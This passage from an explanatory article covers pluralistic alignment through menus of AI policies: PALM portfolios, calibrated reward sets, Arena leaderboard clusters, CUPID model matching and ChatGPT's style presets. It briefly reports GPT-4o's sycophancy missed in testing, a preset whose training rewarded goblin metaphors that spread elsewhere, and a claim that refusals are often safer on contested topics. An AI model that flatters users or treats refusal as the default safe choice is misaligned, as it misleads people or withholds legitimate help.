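where d is the number of qualities, R is the largest total a policy can reach when its average scores are added up without their signs, and F is the largest possible penalty. If training falls short of the best policy, that shortfall adds to the error. The number of policies is at most

d × (2 + (6 ÷ μ) × ln(1 ÷ α))^(d − 1)

The table gives this limit when α is 0.01.

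| μ | Share of the best value guaranteed, before the extra loss | Limit for two qualities | Limit for three qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 557 | About 232,000 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 225 | About 38,000 |

No provider could offer menus that large, but the portfolios in the experiments were far smaller. The next table shows the largest portfolio reported for each task.

| Task | Qualities | Grid points | Policies trained | Policies kept |
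|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistance | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer, a set of general prompts | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

The limit in one table covers the worst case, while the other table reports the largest shortfall on a sample of test weights, for small portfolio sizes the researchers chose beforehand. PALM's shortfalls were generally smaller than those of portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, although PALM had to train extra policies to find the ones it kept. The experiments therefore show that choosing the weights carefully helps, but not that three to six policies would meet the 80% guarantee.

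Choosing a menu's policies carefully can make a difference that users would notice. Kim and colleagues compared two menus of three policies on the question of whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. In the evenly spaced menu, the policy with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one of the two extreme policies. In PALM's menu, the middle policy had weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and its answer was clearly different.

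PALM doesn't need to estimate Ana's weights, but its menu still depends on the reward models. If a "helpfulness" model is fitted to pooled comparisons, it scores every policy by a compromise between Ana's idea of helpfulness and Ben's, and no choice of weights can separate the two. The weights can't be negative, so the guarantee doesn't cover Chloe, who dislikes warmth. It also doesn't cover tastes that no weighted sum can represent, such as Ben's insistence on a minimum of accuracy. But these failures do less damage here than in a personal reward model, because users can see when nothing on the menu suits them.

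### Building the menu from disagreement

A provider without a list of qualities could derive policies from people's disagreements. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of weighted reward models and build a policy from each. They call the set *pairwise calibrated* if, for every two answers, the share of the total weight held by models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it.

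In the population where 60% rank the answers blunt, warm, bulleted and 40% rank them warm, bulleted, blunt, two reward models with those rankings, weighted 60% and 40%, reproduce every pairwise split exactly. A pooled fit put the warm answer first for everyone, but with two models the majority can pick a blunt policy and the minority a warm one.

Calibration doesn't require many models, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need to ask everybody. If k randomly chosen people each contributed their own reward model, the average squared error in the splits would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be 10 percentage points or less. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt and with every split known, so the researchers build theirs one model at a time. Each new model learns from the errors the earlier ones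 left, and the researchers then refit the weights.

They tested this on three sets of human judgements and one of computer-generated scores. Two to four models together matched the splits better than any single model restricted to picking one answer from each pair. This is a weak baseline, because on a 60-40 pair such a model is wrong by 40 percentage points, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%. Still, the result shows that a few models can disagree with one another in roughly the right proportions, which a menu needs.

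The members of a calibrated set may still not resemble any actual user. Because the method ignores who made each choice, it can't detect which tastes go together. It might offer one policy that writes blunt answers with bullet points and another that writes warm answers with tables, even if everyone who likes bluntness prefers tables. Calibration also applies to how the reward models rank answers, and Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey of social choice that a policy doesn't automatically keep the good properties of the reward model behind it.

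### Five rankings for Arena's votes

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea of a portfolio to whole rankings of chatbots. Other researchers had fitted rankings to individual Arena users, but the dataset in this study doesn't identify voters, so the study grouped votes by the language of the prompt, the language family and the kind of task. It used about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 chatbots and 116 languages. It fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes and another to all the votes together, which gave 389 rankings.

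A ranking *covers* a vote if it gives the losing chatbot a probability of at most λ of winning. If λ is 0.35, the ranking must have given the actual winner at least a 65% chance. A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. The table shows how many rankings a portfolio needed to cover 95% of the votes.

| Lowest chance the ranking may give the actual winner | Rankings needed |
|---|---|
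| 40% | 3 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 65% | 5 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 95% | 7 |

In Moondra and colleagues' main comparison, five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

Coverage can't support that conclusion, because two rankings in exactly opposite orders, both with large gaps between chatbots, would cover every vote even if all the voters had tossed coins. The last row of the table is suspicious, since people's choices are too inconsistent for any model to predict 95% of them with 95% confidence. Coverage is that high because a vote can be covered by another group's ranking, and because the researchers measured coverage on the same votes they used for fitting. Rankings fitted to about 50 votes on 52 chatbots also tend to have extreme scores, which help them cover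 votes. One of the portfolios, for example, includes the ranking for prompts in Latin.

The paper also reports that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same two chatbots. This would happen even if everyone had the same tastes, provided the better chatbot won 64% of the time.

There is better evidence that language divides the groups. Rankings fitted to one language or language family had much larger gaps between chatbots than rankings fitted to a kind of task, an hour of the day or a random set of votes. Grok-4 came third overall but last of the 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. These differences are probably overstated where groups are small. They may also reflect how well each chatbot writes Arabic rather than what Arabic speakers like. A provider can detect the language of a prompt without asking the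 user to choose. Language would not separate Ana from Ben, since both write in English.

A menu of the most popular chatbots can waste places on near-copies. The study's five highest-ranked chatbots overall included three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also estimated how many votes different sets of chatbots covered, where a chatbot covers a vote if it would probably match or beat the one the voter picked. Adding the second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the first raised coverage only from 10.6% to 11.3%. Six chatbots chosen to complement one another covered 61% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six. The exact figures deserve caution because the researchers inferred coverage from the rankings.

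### Matching a user to a chatbot

Ana can try three policies herself, but she would need help with 25. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, describe a system that finds a chatbot for one user through a short series of comparisons. In each round, CUPID selects two chatbots, the user enters a prompt and picks the better answer, and the user can add a comment such as "I need a cheap model". CUPID then updates a score for every chatbot:

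score = estimated utility + bonus for uncertainty + bonus for fitting the comment − cost penalty − penalty for appearing recently

The two chatbots with the highest scores appear next. The uncertainty bonus gives untried chatbots a chance to appear, and the cost penalty grows when the search uses up its budget too fast.

CUPID reintroduces the latent utility that a menu of ready-made policies was supposed to avoid. It assumes that the user chooses between chatbots as in Thurstone's model, and lets the chatbots' utilities vary with goals the user hasn't stated. This is easier than fitting a personal reward model, because CUPID estimates utilities for 25 chatbots instead of every possible answer. But it has to assume that one chatbot is right for all of Ana's prompts.

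Nguyen and colleagues first tested CUPID on 20 simulated users choosing among 25 OpenAI models. It found a suitable model every time, after an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds depending on the set-up. The test was fairly easy, because in one set-up ten of the 25 models were equally suitable, and the language model that interpreted the comments could read the candidate models' specifications.

In a user study, 51 people compared answers or images in pairs selected either by CUPID or by an Arena-style method that ignored cost. They then rated the two winning models on new prompts, without knowing which method had found which. CUPID's choices were cheaper and about as good or better, and its advantage was larger when participants had vaguer goals. The study didn't follow people into everyday use, so it doesn't show whether they would have kept the model they chose.

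### The presets in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already offers a menu of this kind. OpenAI's help page lists a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When a user asks whether it is overthinking to worry about a message that someone read an hour ago without replying, ChatGPT in the Efficient style answers that an hour's silence is not unusual and supports no conclusion. In the Friendly style, it says much the same but compares the worry to a loose tooth that the mind keeps poking. Ana would presumably choose Efficient and Ben would choose Friendly.

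The presets affect ChatGPT's conversational replies, but not everything it writes. If Ben chose Friendly and asked for an email to the recruiter, its style would follow his instructions and the context. His saved memories and custom instructions can also override the preset.

PALM trains or configures a policy for each set of weights, whereas a preset can be little more than a paragraph of text. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, compares presets to instructions about tone and detail placed in a prompt. One network can then serve every preset at little extra cost, but the presets may not stay separate if the developer also trains the network on them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to Nerdy, a former preset whose training unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. According to Gizmodo, the habit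 spread beyond that preset, and OpenAI withdrew Nerdy and removed the reward. Ana's answers could therefore mention goblins because of training for a preset she never chose.

The same episode produced a rare figure on how much people use a preset. Android Authority reports that Nerdy accounted for about one in 40 ChatGPT responses but two-thirds of all uses of the word "goblin". The word was nearly 80 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. The one-in-40 figure measures the share of responses, not users, and doesn't show whether people who stayed with the default had tried anything else.

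Users notice when a policy they like disappears. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* recalls the outcry when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many found less friendly. OpenAI responded by letting people choose between models, and later added controls for four traits, including warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, each with settings for more, less and default. These controls allow 81 combinations, so a user is now setting weights rather than choosing from a short menu, and has the difficult task of predicting what each setting will do.

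### Judging a policy from a few answers

Users see only a few of a policy's answers before choosing it. Suppose Ana would prefer the blunt policy's answer to the warm policy's on 70% of her prompts. If she compares the two on one prompt, she has a 70% chance of choosing the policy that suits her better. With five prompts and a majority decision, the chance is 84%, and with nine it is 90%. If she would prefer the blunt policy on only 60% of prompts, nine comparisons give her a 73% chance, though a mistake then matters less. A menu of six policies has 15 pairs, and few people would compare each pair nine times.

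A user's choice of policy also depends on which prompts she tries, since a policy that suits her questions about jobs may not suit her questions about grief. Letting her switch at any time helps if she remembers the option.

A shorter menu can make mistakes less likely, even if it leaves out something the user likes. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses users who pick from an algorithm's shortlist and sometimes misjudge their own preferences. In one example, the first of three routes is best for a driver, but one time in ten she mistakes the second for the best. A navigation app that ranks the routes differently from her, and so shows her only the first and third, serves her better because she can no longer make that mistake.

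The same thing can happen with policies. Suppose Ana values the blunt policy at 2, the warm one at 1 and the bulleted one at 0, while Ben values the warm policy at 2, the bulleted one at 1 and the blunt one at 0. Both choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The table shows the average utility each of them gets from different menus.

| Menu | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All three policies | 1.58 | 1.58 |
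| Blunt and warm | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| Blunt and bulleted | 1.76 | 0.73 |

The last menu is best for Ana because she rarely confuses the blunt policy with the bulleted one, but it leaves out Ben's favourite. The menu of blunt and warm leaves both Ana and Ben better off than the full menu does. Song and colleagues call this *uplift*, meaning that every type of user does better than they would by choosing alone from all the options.

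Leaving out a near-favourite doesn't always help. Song and colleagues prove that a user loses if the algorithm ranks their favourite lower, and gains if it reorders only the options they value least. For options in between, a user who chooses almost at random does best when everything on the menu is good. Maximising average utility can also fail a minority. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the best menu on average suits the 99%. Varying the menu at random sometimes achieves uplift where a fixed menu can't, because the few who want an unusual policy will usually pick it when it appears, and most others will ignore it.

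### When people choose what pleases them

Song and colleagues treat mistakes as random, so more careful comparison reduces them. But when flattery biases a user's choices, more comparisons can make the user both more likely to choose the wrong policy and more certain of that choice. Suppose an honest policy is worth 2 to Ben and a flattering one is worth 1, but the pleasure of being flattered makes the second seem worth 3. He will pick the flattering answer 73% of the time. If he compares the two policies on nine prompts and goes with the majority, his chance of choosing the flattering policy rises to 93%.

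Developers can make this mistake too. Fortune reports that after some updates to GPT-4o, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that OpenAI had apparently missed the problem in testing. GPT-4o was also the model whose replacement caused the outcry. Its users may have missed its warmth, its flattery or both, and their wish to have it back doesn't show which.

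The analysis of noisy users suggests leaving out an option that people tend to mistake for a better one. But the provider then needs evidence other than Ben's choices to judge what serves him. For a medical question, that could mean checking whether the answers are correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest removing fluent but inaccurate models before the user sees them, and using test prompts that experts have approved.

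### What the provider still has to decide

A menu that covers every weight vector also covers users who give safety no weight. In the comparison of answers about killing rabbits, both menus included a policy trained with all the weight on the general quality score and none on the safety score. A provider using PALM would have to exclude such weights before building the menu, for example by requiring at least 30% on safety. OpenAI keeps its safety rules outside the menu, so changing ChatGPT's preset doesn't change them.

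A menu built from disagreement can also include extreme policies. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues remove reward models that disagree with the population far more often than necessary, and prove that the remaining set stays nearly calibrated if the original was accurate enough. However, their test measures only how unusual a model is, so it could remove a harmless preference for answers in verse along with a preference for cruelty. Someone therefore has to check what is being removed. Halpern and colleagues also argue that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a policy that mirrors one side's views.

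The provider also chooses the default, which matters a great deal if most people never open the settings. Ben won't benefit from a warm policy on the menu until he finds it.
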